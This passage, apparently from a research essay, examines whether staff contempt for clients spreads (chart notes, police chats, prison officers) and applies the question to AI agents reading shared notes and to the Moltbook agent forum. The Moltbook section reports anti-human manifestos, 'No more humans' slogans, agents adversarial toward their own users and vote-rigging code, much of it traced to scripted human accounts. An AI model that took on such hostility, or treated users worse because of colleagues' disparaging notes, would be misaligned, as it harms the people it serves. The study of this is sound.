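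The neutral note reported that the man had eight to ten pain crises a year, usually needed opioids in the emergency department, and still had pain of ten out of ten. The other called him "narcotic dependent," mentioned that he was there frequently, and used the word "insists" to report the same pain score. The researchers randomly assigned 413 medical students and junior doctors to read one of the notes, then asked what they thought of him. The junior doctors also chose how to treat his pain.

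On an attitude scale from 7 to 35, where higher is warmer, readers of the neutral note averaged 25.6 and readers of the stigmatising note averaged 20.6. The stigmatising note also led the junior doctors to choose less intensive pain treatment, with an average of 5.56 against 6.22 on a scale from 2 to 7. These differences are about 18% of the attitude scale's range and about 13% of the treatment scale's. Most of the effect on attitudes therefore seems to have carried over into the treatment the doctors would have given, although comparing two different scales gives only a rough indication.

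Readers were randomly assigned to one of the notes, so the two groups should have been alike in everything else. The wording therefore caused the difference between them, rather than a bad week with the patient or a ward that attracted unsympathetic people.

Patient charts are the closest human parallel to agents' persistent memory. A student who hears a colleague call a patient a crock also hears the tone of voice and knows whether that colleague is a habitual grumbler. Someone who reads the chart has only the text, perhaps written months earlier by a stranger on another shift, and is about to make a decision about the patient. An agent that reads the notes board before its first call is in nearly the same position.

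The parallel isn't perfect. A real doctor can meet the patient and form an opinion of him, which might undo some of the note's effect, but the participants in the experiment couldn't. The note was also about one patient, while "time-wasters" covers everyone who wants a refund. And the experiment followed the attitude across only one handover. Goddu and her co-authors didn't ask the readers to write the next note, so nobody knows whether "insists" would have carried over into a second or third note.

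Such language appears in real charts, more often for some patients than others. In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Michael Sun and colleagues (2022) used a computer to search 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at an academic medical centre in Chicago for words such as "noncompliant" and "agitated". The odds of having at least one such word in their notes were about two and a half times as high for Black patients as for white patients. Some of those descriptions were no doubt accurate. But if such words lead the next doctor to treat a patient less generously, as they did with Goddu's junior doctors, the patients already described most harshly will also lose most.

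### Group chats

Workers talk in group chats much as they would in a canteen, but the chats leave a written record. The best-documented case is Operation Hotton, nine linked investigations by the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which handles serious complaints against the police in England and Wales. It began in 2018 with an allegation of sexual misconduct at a London police station and came to focus on officers at Charing Cross. Investigators found WhatsApp and Facebook messages on the officers' phones that were full of racism, misogyny and homophobia, along with jokes about rape and domestic violence.

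According to the watchdog's 2022 report, officers at Charing Cross excused the messages as banter. Colleagues who objected to the behaviour risked ridicule and isolation, and some kept quiet because of it. Among the schoolchildren whom Eder recorded, an early objection made further disagreement more likely. But objecting at Charing Cross was so risky that a new officer might have read weeks of messages without seeing anybody do it, and could reasonably have concluded that everyone agreed.

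The watchdog rejected the idea that a few "bad apples" were to blame. Louise Casey's 2023 review of the Metropolitan Police went further and found institutional racism, misogyny and homophobia across the force. Her 2022 interim findings help to explain why such conduct could last. Of the 1,809 officers and staff who had faced more than one misconduct case since 2013, the force had dismissed 13, or less than 1%.

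In October 2025 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast footage from a reporter who had spent seven months undercover in the custody suite at Charing Cross. It showed officers making racist and misogynistic remarks and enjoying stories about the use of force. The broadcast came more than three years after the Hotton report, and by then the force had disbanded the team at the centre of the original investigation.

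The attitudes may have passed from one set of officers to the next, but they may also have lasted because the station kept the same kind of work and the force kept recruiting from the same pool. In 2022 the police inspectorate for England and Wales had concluded that it was too easy for the wrong people to join the police and to stay. If that is right, some of the officers in the chats could have brought their opinions with them, and the phones merely recorded what they would have said anyway. The investigators were following up a complaint, so they couldn't compare these teams with teams that had no such chat.

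### Influence or like-minded company

If ten police officers on a team have drawn an unusual number of complaints, they may have picked up bad habits from each other. But a manager may also have put the difficult officers together, or the team may patrol a district where any officer would attract complaints. A researcher has to rule out these other explanations to show that officers influence each other, and two studies of police misconduct used different methods to try to do so.

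In *Causal peer effects in police misconduct*, Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart (2019) used records of about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014. Their method relied on people changing groups. When an officer moves from a well-behaved group to a badly behaved one, the officer's character and upbringing stay the same while the colleagues change, so if the officer's conduct then gets worse, the new colleagues become a more plausible cause.

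Simply comparing officers who moved could still mislead, since managers might move officers who are already getting into trouble. Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart therefore used instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor that changes how much misconduct an officer's colleagues have committed but can affect the officer only through them. Any link between that factor and the officer's later conduct should then reflect the colleagues' influence. The method fails if the factor affects the officer in some other way, and the data alone can't rule that out.

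"Causal peer effects in police misconduct" reports that a 10% increase in colleagues' earlier misconduct raised an officer's own later misconduct by 8%. These are relative changes. If the share of colleagues with a misconduct record rose from 10 in 100 to 11 in 100, an officer's chance of later misconduct would rise from, say, 5% to about 5.4%. That is a small change for one officer, but each officer is also someone else's colleague, so part of the increase is passed on.

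Cohen Simpson and David Kirk (2022), in *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, did not find that Dallas police officers became more likely to earn a disciplinary record after working with colleagues who had one. They used 1,165,136 emergency calls answered by 3,475 officers in 2013 and 2014 to work out who had worked together each day. Officers often answer the same call because they are free and nearby, which gives them less chance to choose like-minded company. The model allowed some officers to be more prone to misconduct than others from the start and took account of the neighbourhoods they patrolled.

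Contact between officers made no detectable difference to misconduct. The officer's own past record, a general proneness to trouble and the neighbourhood did predict it. Without adjusting for these factors, a researcher could easily have mistaken a group of trouble-prone officers in a hard district for evidence that misconduct was spreading from one officer to another.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The London study grouped people who worked under the same manager, often for months. In Dallas, two officers might have shared only half an hour at a burglary, which gave them little time to learn each other's opinion of householders. The Dallas study also counted only misconduct that the department had formally punished, so it would have missed habits that colleagues shared and supervisors tolerated. It seems likely that misconduct can spread through lasting membership of a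 group but usually doesn't spread through brief contact. But this rests on one study that found an effect and one that didn't, in different cities and with different measures, and neither recorded what the officers thought of the public.

The refund agents are in some ways closer to the London case. They share managers and rules, and they read the same board every morning. But if all forty are copies of one model, the problem of like-minded company becomes much worse, because they would probably behave alike even if they never read each other's notes. If all forty turn against refund callers in the same week, they may have influenced one another, or they may have reacted the same way to the same calls.

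### How long a norm lasts after its founders leave

In a 1961 experiment, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell created a small society in a laboratory to study what happens to a belief after the people who started it have gone. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light appears to drift in a completely dark room. People who judged the distance on their own estimated that the light moved a little under four inches on average.

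Jacobs and Campbell started their groups with confederates, who worked for the experimenters and said that the light had moved about sixteen inches. A real participant who heard these estimates gave much larger ones than people judging alone. After each round of judgements, a new participant replaced one confederate, until all the confederates were gone. From then on, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving participant after each round. Each round counted as a generation, and after a few generations nobody in the room had ever met a confederate.

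Newcomers went on giving inflated estimates for about four or five generations after the last confederate left, only because the people before them had done so. But the estimates shrank throughout, and in the end the groups gave much the same answers as people who had never heard anyone else's.

The exaggeration faded because each newcomer compromised between what the others said and what the light seemed to do. Suppose each generation keeps 60% of the exaggeration it inherits (an invented figure). If the first generation overestimates by twelve inches, the next does so by about seven, and five generations after the first the error is below one inch. The norm can fade without anyone rebelling or even noticing that it is wrong, because everyone can see the light and nobody gains anything by overestimating.

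A norm that helps people can last much longer. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan (1971) ran a similar experiment with groups solving a number problem together, and taught the first members a strategy. Later generations kept a strategy that worked and was easy to use, but quickly dropped a more complicated one.

When contempt for clients lasts for decades in a workplace, something besides habit probably sustains it. In the police department Van Maanen studied, sergeants gave better ratings to recruits who had lost their enthusiasm. On the Kansas wards, each new class of medical students was as short of time as the last, and the patients they called "crocks" took up just as much of it. Removing the people who started the contempt wouldn't be enough to end it in either place, because their successors would have the same reasons to continue.

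The same is true of good habits. eCampusOntario mentions a 1996 study by Stephen Mastrofski and Richard Ritti of police who had taken special training in drink-driving cases. Officers whose departments supported such work were more likely to apply the training, while those whose departments didn't care came to see it as irrelevant. A company that gave its agents one good lesson in courtesy but kept grading them on call length could expect a similar result.

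In the refund shop, the six-minute target keeps the label "time-wasters" useful. If the managers exempted refund calls from it, Jacobs and Campbell's result suggests that the label would fade as agents dealt with ordinary people who had broken kettles. But each of Jacobs and Campbell's participants could look at the light, while an agent may have only the board to go by. The participants also heard only the people who were still in the room, whereas agents can still read the original note on the board, in the words of the agent that wrote it.

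## The view that talk among colleagues does clients little harm

Sociologists have learned much of what they know about police officers' contempt for the public by listening to officers talk among themselves. In *Police (canteen) sub-culture. An appreciation*, Waddington (1999) argued that such talk is poor evidence of what officers do on duty. He reviewed the research on police subculture and concluded that writers used the idea more to condemn the police than to explain their behaviour.

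Waddington treated the canteen, a police station's cafeteria, as a separate setting from the street. In the canteen, officers act in front of other officers, and their talk gives some meaning to work that is often frustrating. Suppose an officer spends a night shift filling in forms and cleaning up after a drunk who was sick in the van. At breakfast he tells his colleagues that the town is full of animals and that only the police keep them under control. The story makes the shift sound worthwhile. It doesn't follow that he was rough with the drunk or will be rough with the next one.

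To check this, a researcher has to observe the same officers in the canteen and on the street. Smith and Gray's *Police and People in London* (1985, first published in 1983) drew on two years of observation and a survey of 1,770 officers. *Black Police Associations and the Police Occupational Culture* (O'Neill and Holdaway, 2007) cites it as an early source on racist banter in police canteens. People who share Waddington's view tend to cite it instead for its finding that, on patrol, officers who talked this way were often relaxed and friendly with Black Londoners.

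But Smith and Gray also found misconduct on the street. Their observations and accounts from the public included rudeness, racial prejudice, and problems with stop and search and the use of force. Confidence in the police was dangerously low among West Indian Londoners. The officers' talk may well have been worse than most of their conduct, but that doesn't show the two were unrelated.

In a 1966 study, Albert Reiss found a similar gap when he sent 36 observers out with the police in Boston, Chicago and Washington. More than three quarters of the white officers working in mainly Black districts made prejudiced remarks about Black people in front of an observer, yet officers used undue force on white suspects at about twice the rate they used it on Black suspects. But a count of undue force can miss milder mistreatment, such as being curt, slow or suspicious, and the officers knew someone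 was watching.

The gap can be wide in other trades too. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than nine in ten of those that replied said no. A clerk facing two polite guests with luggage has reasons to be decent that don't occur to somebody answering a letter. (The person who answered may also never have met the couple.)

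These studies mostly compare groups. Even in a group that talks worse than it behaves, the members who talk worst may also treat people worst. Suppose 60 of the 100 officers at a station make contemptuous remarks, and only ten search people without good reason. If all ten are among the 60, then one in six of the officers who make such remarks carries out bad searches, and none of the other officers do. The remarks would then be a useful warning, even though most of the officers who make them don't carry out bad searches.

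### Complaining as a way to bear the work

Complaining to each other might even help clients, if it keeps staff fit to serve them. In *Communities of Coping*, Korczynski (2003) drew on research in four call centres in Australia and the United States. Customers were a key source of both pleasure and pain for staff, who turned to each other to cope with the distress that abusive callers could cause. Korczynski saw this as part of what the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called collective emotional labour, the shared work of managing feelings so that employees can show customers the emotions the job requires.

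On this account, a clerk whose customer has just screamed at her about his phone bill mutes her headset, tells her neighbour what an idiot he was, gets a laugh, and answers the next call in a pleasant voice. If she couldn't complain to her neighbour, she might take her anger out on the next caller. A manager who banned the grumbling to protect customers could easily make the service worse.

It's less clear that complaining makes people calmer. In a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Brad Bushman, students received an insulting review of an essay they had written. Those who then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them ended up angrier and more aggressive than those who sat quietly for a couple of minutes. Talking to a colleague differs from hitting a bag because the colleague can point out that the caller really was overcharged, but the difference may be smaller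 if the colleague only agrees that the caller was an idiot.

### Thinking that everyone else agrees

Backstage talk can also give a false picture of what most workers think. In *pluralistic ignorance*, members of a group systematically misjudge each other's attitudes. Typically, most of them privately reject a view but believe that most of the others hold it. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes an early example from a survey by the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport. Most of the white fraternity members surveyed said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to keep them out because they thought most other members objected.

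Some of the best evidence comes from prisons. Klofas and Toch (1982), in *Guard Subculture Myth*, found that prison officers overestimated their colleagues' cynicism and underestimated their professionalism. The same two researchers gave detailed figures in another article that year, Toch and Klofas's *Alienation and Desire for Job Enrichment Among Correction Officers* (1982). They gave out 1,739 questionnaires at four maximum-security prisons and got 832 back. The officers gave their own opinions and then guessed how other officers at their prison would answer. These are some of the results from one of the prisons, where about 168 officers responded:

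| Statement | Officers who agreed | Officers who expected most colleagues to agree |
|---|---|---|
| An officer's only concern is prison security | 17% | 53% |
| Counselling is a job for counsellors, not officers | 27% | 57% |
| It's important for an officer to have compassion | 74% | 47% |
| An officer should sometimes be an advocate for an inmate | 56% | 27% |

Only about one in six officers thought security was all they should care about, but more than half expected most of their colleagues to think so. An officer who felt sorry for a prisoner could easily have thought he was the only one who did.

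About one officer in five believed that nearly all officers held the cynical view. Those who believed this tended to be young, inexperienced and themselves fairly hostile to inmates. Miller reports that Klofas and Toch also found that the most hardline officers were likely to see themselves as spokesmen for the rest. If so, a visitor to the staff room would have heard a lot from the officers whose views were least typical.

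Other prison studies have found similar results. Kauffman (1981), in *Prison Officers' Attitudes and Perceptions of Attitudes*, gave 273 officers at nine Connecticut institutions eight hypothetical situations. In every situation, the officers thought their colleagues were less sympathetic to inmates than they said they were themselves. Sympathetic officers tended to feel isolated, while unsympathetic ones thought they were in the mainstream whether they were or not. Grekul (1999), in *Pluralistic Ignorance in a Prison Community*, surveyed 92 staff and 125 inmates at a Canadian prison and found that the staff misjudged opinion in their own group even more than the inmates did. Cook and Lane (2014), in *Professional Orientation and Pluralistic Ignorance Among Jail Correctional Officers*, reported a similar error among jail officers.

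Officers may have overstated their own compassion, which would explain some of these results. They could choose whether to sign Toch and Klofas's questionnaire, and 77% did. An officer who signs a form that his managers will see may claim more compassion than he has, but he has no such reason to exaggerate his colleagues' compassion. That alone would produce a gap between how officers described themselves and how they described their colleagues, and an officer's guess about the others might be closer to the truth than his account of himself.

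The officers weren't especially trusting, either. Across the four prisons, 77% thought it a good principle not to get "close" to convicts. Many seem to have been wary of inmates without despising them, and a rude joke in the staff room doesn't show which of the two an officer feels.

Toch and Klofas also found that 85% of officers with more than twenty years' service thought compassion important, compared with 66% of those with less than five. This counts against the idea that hardened veterans teach contempt to well-meaning recruits. But they surveyed the officers only once, so perhaps the ones who couldn't stand prisoners had already left.

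This may not hold for the police. Klofas (1984), in *Reconsidering Prison Personnel*, argued that prison officers don't have a true subculture and that research on the police had found something different. Prison officers work at scattered posts and are much less likely than police officers to socialise with each other after work. New ones often learn the job from inmates rather than from colleagues. A police recruit who spends his first weeks in a car with a veteran and his evenings in a bar with the rest of the shift has far more chance to pick up his colleagues' opinions.

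Still, police officers do dissent. One officer responsible for policing an open drug scene in Copenhagen told an interviewer that he had always been fascinated by a famous 1953 poster of a policeman holding up traffic for a family of ducks. He saw himself as that policeman, with "our street people" as the ducklings. For *Police culture in a diverse society*, Loftus (2007) spent eighteen months with officers in Staffordshire while their force was trying to change its culture. She found that officers responded to the changes in different ways, but that old ways of thinking and behaving persisted enough to hinder reform.

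The talk can do harm even when most workers are decent and stay silent. The fraternity members had no objection to minority students but kept them out because they thought the others wanted that. Miller points out that people who hide their real opinion to fit in also mislead everyone watching them. If ten clerks each laugh at a joke they dislike, an eleventh has good reason to think it's popular.

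The mistaken belief can also become true. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who asked students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus. Students thought the average student was more comfortable with it than they were. Over time, the men's attitudes moved towards what they had thought was the average, but the women's did not.

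### What jokes do to those who hear them

The officers at Charing Cross described the messages investigators read in Operation Hotton as banter, and people do often joke about things they would never do. Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson's *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (2004) sets out a theory of how jokes at a group's expense could still affect the way people treat that group. In this theory, listeners who go along with such a joke stop being serious for a moment and tacitly agree that in this company it's all right to make light of mistreating the group. People who are already prejudiced are the most likely to accept this norm, which then lets them act on feelings they would otherwise have kept in check.

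On this theory, jokes can do harm without changing anybody's attitude, because they change what prejudiced people think they can get away with. Ford and three colleagues tested this in *More Than "Just a Joke"* (2008). In one experiment, men watched either sexist or neutral comedy sketches and then decided how to cut the budgets of five student organisations, one of which was for women. The more hostile a man was towards women, the more he cut from the women's organisation, but only if he had watched the sexist sketches. The hostile men also thought that other people present would approve of the cuts.

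This suggests that Waddington could be right about most officers and still wrong about the ones who matter most to the public. If five of the 50 officers in a canteen are seriously prejudiced, the jokes may not affect the other 45 but could still make one of the five treat someone he stops worse. However, the budgets belonged to student clubs, and the men were strangers watching comedy clips. A police officer knows his colleagues well and may know what they will tolerate without hearing them joke.

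In *Making Fun of Patients*, Delese Wear and colleagues (2006) held five group discussions with 58 third- and fourth-year students at a medical school in Ohio about the students' own jokes. The students defended much of the humour as a way of coping with stress, which fits Korczynski's account. They also said that senior doctors often started the joking and that students followed their lead.

But the students didn't joke about all patients equally. They treated very fat patients as fair game, along with people whose drinking, drug use or recklessness had put them in hospital. If the jokes only relieved distress, one would expect most to be about the most distressing cases, such as dying children. The targets were a lot like the patients whom Jeffery's casualty doctors called "rubbish" and kept waiting. Wear and her colleagues asked the students about their humour but didn't measure how they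 treated patients, so the jokes might not have affected treatment in Ohio. The randomised experiment on chart notes gives better reason to worry, because a colleague's wording changed the treatment that junior doctors chose.

A joke may also be harder to object to than a plain insult. In *Is banter bullying or a necessary part of the police officer toolkit*, Durrant (2024) examined banter among British police officers and staff. The people being joked about took the jokes as a sign of acceptance, but Durrant concluded that banter often helped maintain an exclusionary masculine culture that others were reluctant to challenge. These jokes were about colleagues, who could answer back, unlike clients who are not present to hear what is said about them.

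### What carries over to agents

The refund shop's forty agents do much the same job as the staff in Korczynski's call centres, but those staff complained because callers had upset them. An agent may have no distress to relieve. If so, writing a note that calls refund callers "time-wasters" does nothing for the agent, and the main reason for tolerating such talk among people doesn't apply. The shop could then delete the insult and keep any useful facts in the note, with no risk that the agents would take their frustration out on the next caller.

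This is an argument rather than a finding. But if agents grumble merely in imitation of people, the workplace could have the grumbling without the relief it brings people.

Another argument is that agents' conduct could follow their talk more closely than people's does. A language model produces its output from the text it has been given and what it has already written. That output includes its actions as an agent, such as paying a refund or asking for another photograph, because it acts by writing commands. If the shop loads the notes board into the agent's prompt before each call, the word "time-wasters" is part of the input the agent uses to decide what to do about a broken kettle.

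Waddington's officer leaves his audience behind when he leaves the canteen, and a frightened old man in front of him gives him new reasons for acting. But the agent could have its colleagues' talk and the caller's words in the same context, where the caller's first sentence might come a few lines below a colleague's opinion of callers.

There are good objections to this. Text can be in the prompt without having much influence. The prompt also contains the shop's refund policy and the caller's own explanation, and the model's training may make it helpful enough to ignore a sour remark. Models have also learned from writing by and about people who complain rudely over lunch but treat customers kindly. A model that imitates a weary clerk on the notes board might also imitate the clerk's courtesy to callers. Only tests of what agents do after reading such notes could show which influence is stronger.

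The gap could be even wider in agents than in people. If an agent writes something contemptuous at the end of a session and no later session loads it, the remark can't affect anyone's refund. A police officer can't forget what he said at breakfast so completely. How much the agents' talk matters may therefore depend less on the agents than on which files the shop's engineers put in the prompt.

Pluralistic ignorance might also carry over to agents, in a slightly different form. Suppose three of the forty agents write 20 of the 25 notes about refund callers, all of them rude, while most of the others, if asked without seeing the board, would say that refund callers usually have a good reason to ring. The board would then be as misleading about the group's opinion as the loudest officers in a prison staff room. The sympathetic prison officer still remembered his own opinion the next day. An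 agent keeps the dispositions its training gave it, but unless it wrote its disagreement down, it starts the next morning with 20 rude notes to read and no memory of having disagreed.

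## The view that agents' complaints about humans are role play

Both views described so far assume that agents' complaints about humans are the agents' own. Sceptics doubt this. They think most of what agents write against humans comes from the people who run them, the instructions those people write, or the human writing that the models learned from. In their view, an agent that declares humanity obsolete is playing a part, and a reader who takes the post for contempt is mistaking a performance for a real attitude.

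Most of the argument has been about Moltbook, the public forum for AI agents, which opened in late January 2026.

### How agents post there

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called submolts. People can read the site but have no button for posting. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant, and they post by sending commands to the site's servers.

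An agent's character comes largely from text files, which OpenClaw loads into the prompt when the agent wakes. The owner describes the agent's personality, including its tone, interests and limits, in a file called SOUL.md. MEMORY.md holds what the agent chose to keep from earlier sessions. Moltbook supplies a file called SKILL.md, which explains how to use the site and suggests things to post about, such as something the agent helped its human with that day.

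A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes to four hours, according to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The agent fetches the site's latest instructions, reads some posts, may write something, and goes dormant again. Its owner can also tell it what to post at any time. The owner's instructions could range from posting whatever it likes to copying out a text word for word, as Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out.

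Within days the agents were discussing their own consciousness and had a lobster-themed religion. Some posts attacked humans. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed the site's first nine days, when the highest-scoring post was "NUCLEAR WAR", with 730,718 upvotes. Another popular post urged agents to break free of their "human chains". A manifesto by an agent named "evil", demanding the "total deletion" of human influence, drew 2,966 comments. Other posts were pettier, closer to the refund agents' note about "time-wasters". In a legal-advice forum for agents, Astral Codex Ten found some that seemed adversarial towards the agent's own user.

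The site went offline around 1 February, after researchers at the security firm Wiz discovered that anyone could read its database. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, which belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Anyone with an agent's access key could post as that agent.

Meta bought Moltbook in March. By May the site had more than 200,000 verified agents, 2 million posts and 15 million comments (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*). Far fewer agents post regularly. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) counted 3,479 authors over 15 days in April and May. Agents were still posting in mid-June, when data collection ended for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026).

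### Telling people from timers

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an agent, to estimate which accounts had a person behind them. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals. A person tells an agent to post at irregular times, perhaps twice in five minutes and then not again for a day.

Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Suppose an agent's gaps are 30, 30, 31 and 29 minutes. The average is 30 and the standard deviation is about 0.8, so the coefficient is about 0.03. Gaps of 5, 90, 10 and 15 minutes also average 30, but their standard deviation is about 40, so the coefficient is about 1.34. Dividing by the average makes it possible to compare the regularity of an agent that posts every half hour with that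 of one that posts every four hours.

Li took a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself and one above 1 as a sign that a human was prompting it. Of 22,020 accounts, 7,807 had posted at least three times, the minimum needed to calculate the coefficient. About 27% of these looked autonomous, 37% looked human-prompted, and the remaining 37% fell in between.

Nobody had a list of posts known to have been prompted by people, so Li checked the method indirectly. Accounts with irregular timing were more likely to have owners with no Twitter followers, and posts from those accounts scored higher on a scale of promotional and stilted writing. But timing explained only about 3% of the variation in those scores.

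The outage provided another check because Moltbook reset every agent's access key, and each owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This would make sense if the people actively prompting their agents noticed the outage first.

The outage could also have produced part of this result. An agent that posted every four hours except during the 44-hour outage might have gaps of 4, 4, 48 and 4 hours. Its coefficient would be about 1.47, so Li's method would class it as human-prompted despite its regular schedule. Li doesn't mention excluding the outage when describing the calculation. An agent that woke on time but often decided it had nothing to say would also look irregular.

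The opposite error, mistaking an owner's instruction for the agent's own attitude, matters more for the question of contempt. If an owner writes "you despise humans" in SOUL.md and then leaves the agent alone for a month, it will post hostile messages at regular intervals. The regular timing can show that nobody asked for a particular post, but not whether the hostility came from the agent or its owner.

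### Who wrote the hostile posts

Li looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes. Three themes traced back to accounts with irregular timing, and none to a clearly regular one. Hostility to humans was one of the less clear cases. The first hostile post appeared at about 1 a.m. GMT on 30 January, from an account with a coefficient of 0.88, which is in the range where the method is inconclusive.

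The share of posts that were hostile fell from 0.43% before the outage to 0.14% after it. Li concluded that people had probably staged the manifestos through their agents and stopped when they had to set everything up again. This is possible, but the accounts that came back first were mostly the ones Li considered human-prompted, so one might expect human-made hostility to come back with them. Advertising did come back, rising from 20.1% of posts to 28.0%. Perhaps the people staging manifestos lost interest while the advertisers still had something to sell. The search terms were also crude, since they included "humans are", which would match a post saying that humans are asleep.

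Better evidence comes from the account names. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all the comments on the site, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart, and Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script. Three of these accounts, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data, all calling for agents to awaken or become autonomous. So one person was probably responsible for most of the site's most popular appeals for freedom from humans.

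The posts' scores don't show that agents liked them, either. The post "NUCLEAR WAR" had about 27 upvotes for every agent in Zhang's data. Another post explained a fault in the voting system and included working code that sent 50 votes at once.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, looked into several viral screenshots. He traced some to human marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that had never been on the site.

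None of this proves that agents write such things only when a person tells them to. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked his own agent to take part, and its comments were much like the others. There were also too many comments, arriving too fast, for people to have written them all.

### What the files and the training text supply

An agent that nobody is prompting still has an owner who described its personality. Wilson and colleagues tested how much that description matters by running thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, each for about 400 sessions. Five of them used the same model and differed only in SOUL.md:

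| Agent | Personality in SOUL.md | Average words per post or comment | Disagreeing phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Speaks rarely and with certainty | 9 | 3 |
| Mirror | Agreeable and reserved | 84 | 8 |
| Control | OpenClaw's default | 92 | 11 |
| Contrarian | Argues with others | 122 | 33 |
| Explainer | Helpful and talkative | 261 | 11 |

Contrarian disagreed about three times as often as the default agent, though both used the same model and had access to the same site. Someone who met only Contrarian might well have concluded that Moltbook makes agents quarrelsome. But there was only one agent of each type, and the count of disagreeing phrases included every "but" and "however". Wilson and colleagues also didn't measure what the agents thought of people. The experiment shows that an owner can change an agent's manner with one file, and an owner could probably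 make an agent express contempt for people the same way.

Dube and colleagues inspected the setup of one typical agent and found that its prompt held about 25,300 tokens (pieces of words) of instructions, tool descriptions, personality files and records before it read any of the other agents' posts. A post of ordinary length added 200 tokens, less than 1% of the total. The prompt included instructions to have opinions and to push back when it mattered, and a statement that the agent was becoming someone. An agent that reads this every few hours and then writes a declaration of independence is arguably doing what it was instructed to do.

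However, a post's share of the prompt is a poor measure of its influence. If an agent is replying to a particular post, those 200 tokens matter much more than the description of a calendar tool.

Dube and colleagues also found that an agent saved what it read on the site only if it chose to write it down, so most of it was gone by the next session. This makes Moltbook a poor model of the refund shop, where the notes board is part of the memory. Agents may also keep more of what they read now, because in the later version of OpenClaw that Wilson's agents used, a session continued from one waking to the next, and the software summarised older material when it ran out of room.

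Like the hostile posts, the friendly ones may be scripted. "My human" appeared in 17.2% of posts before the outage, and Li attributed the phrase to Moltbook's own file, which uses it in its suggestions. A sceptic who dismisses the manifestos because somebody scripted them can't cite the affectionate posts as proof that agents are fond of people.

Even an agent with a blank personality file has been trained on many human complaints. Astral Codex Ten notes that Reddit is one of the main sources of training text, so models should be especially good at imitating its users, and Moltbook gives them a copy of Reddit to do it in. Reddit has large forums where shop assistants, waiters and call-centre staff share stories about bad customers. A model trained on thousands of these stories can reproduce their usual plot, in which the customer is wrong, ignores the sign and demands to see the manager.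 When the setting resembles a staff room, such a story is a likely continuation, even if the agent has never dealt with a difficult customer.

Imitation of human writing could also explain why an agent's complaints would sound so much like the ones sociologists recorded in hospitals and police stations, which makes the resemblance weak evidence that the same causes are at work. Sceptics would find it harder to explain a complaint about something that only an agent would mind and that appears nowhere in human writing.

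### What the agents mostly wrote about

Studies of large samples of posts found that open hostility to humans was rare, though their estimates vary. Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts for key phrases and counted 13,644 (9.9%) as favourable to humans and 646 (0.5%) as hostile.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted 106,136 English posts, out of 122,438 posts in total, by the subject of their titles. The largest group, 31%, was about consciousness and the agents' own identity. The next largest were about building and fixing software (22%), trading tokens (18%), greetings and community rituals (16%) and security (8%). The smallest group, 5.4%, was about helping humans. Most posts were neutral in tone, and a program that detects emotion labelled only 1.6% as angry. The posts about helping humans were among the most cheerful, with 53% positive and 8%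 negative.

Agents may have had other things to write about. Workers in a canteen talk about clients because clients take up their day, but many of these agents had been told to talk about themselves. Dube and colleagues found that 103 of the 300 posts they read more closely were about the agent's own work.

The counts of hostile posts are less reliable than they look, because including or missing one person's script can change them enormously. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 posts from the site's first five days and found that a single account, Hackerclaw, had posted 4,535 near-identical messages with slogans such as "No more humans". That is about a tenth of their sample, and seven times as many hostile posts as Zhang and colleagues found in a collection three times the size that covered most of the same days. Either Zhang and colleagues'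 archive did not contain Hackerclaw's messages or their key phrases did not match them.

Jiang and colleagues used a language model to grade the posts for harm. It rated 73% as safe, 10% as toxic (insults, hate speech and the like) and 7% as manipulative, a category that included anti-human rhetoric, flattery and fearmongering. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) applied similar categories to 228,684 posts from the first two and a half weeks and found 3.7% toxic and 12.9% manipulative, though 10a Labs acknowledged that its classifier probably labelled too many posts as manipulative. Neither study counted anti-human posts separately, so the figures give only a rough upper limit on open hostility.

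Tone is hard to measure as well. Li, Ma and colleagues found happiness in 16% of posts and fear in under 2%. Dube and colleagues ran a similar program on a larger collection and found that fear was the most common emotion after neutral, although joy overtook it once they removed spam and empty pleasantries.

Disdain may also be more common than hostility. A note that calls refund callers "time-wasters" contains no threat and none of the phrases that Li searched for, and a program might well classify its tone as neutral. Xu, Wu and Chang captured this milder kind of remark when they counted sweeping judgments about humans on Moltbook. The agents seldom wrote that they wanted people gone, but their generalisations about people's abilities were usually unflattering, which is closer to the hospital staff's use of "rubbish" than to calls for an uprising.

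### Whether the agents changed one another

Even if the complaints are only role play, agents might still pick up roles from each other. The evidence that they do comes mainly from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month.

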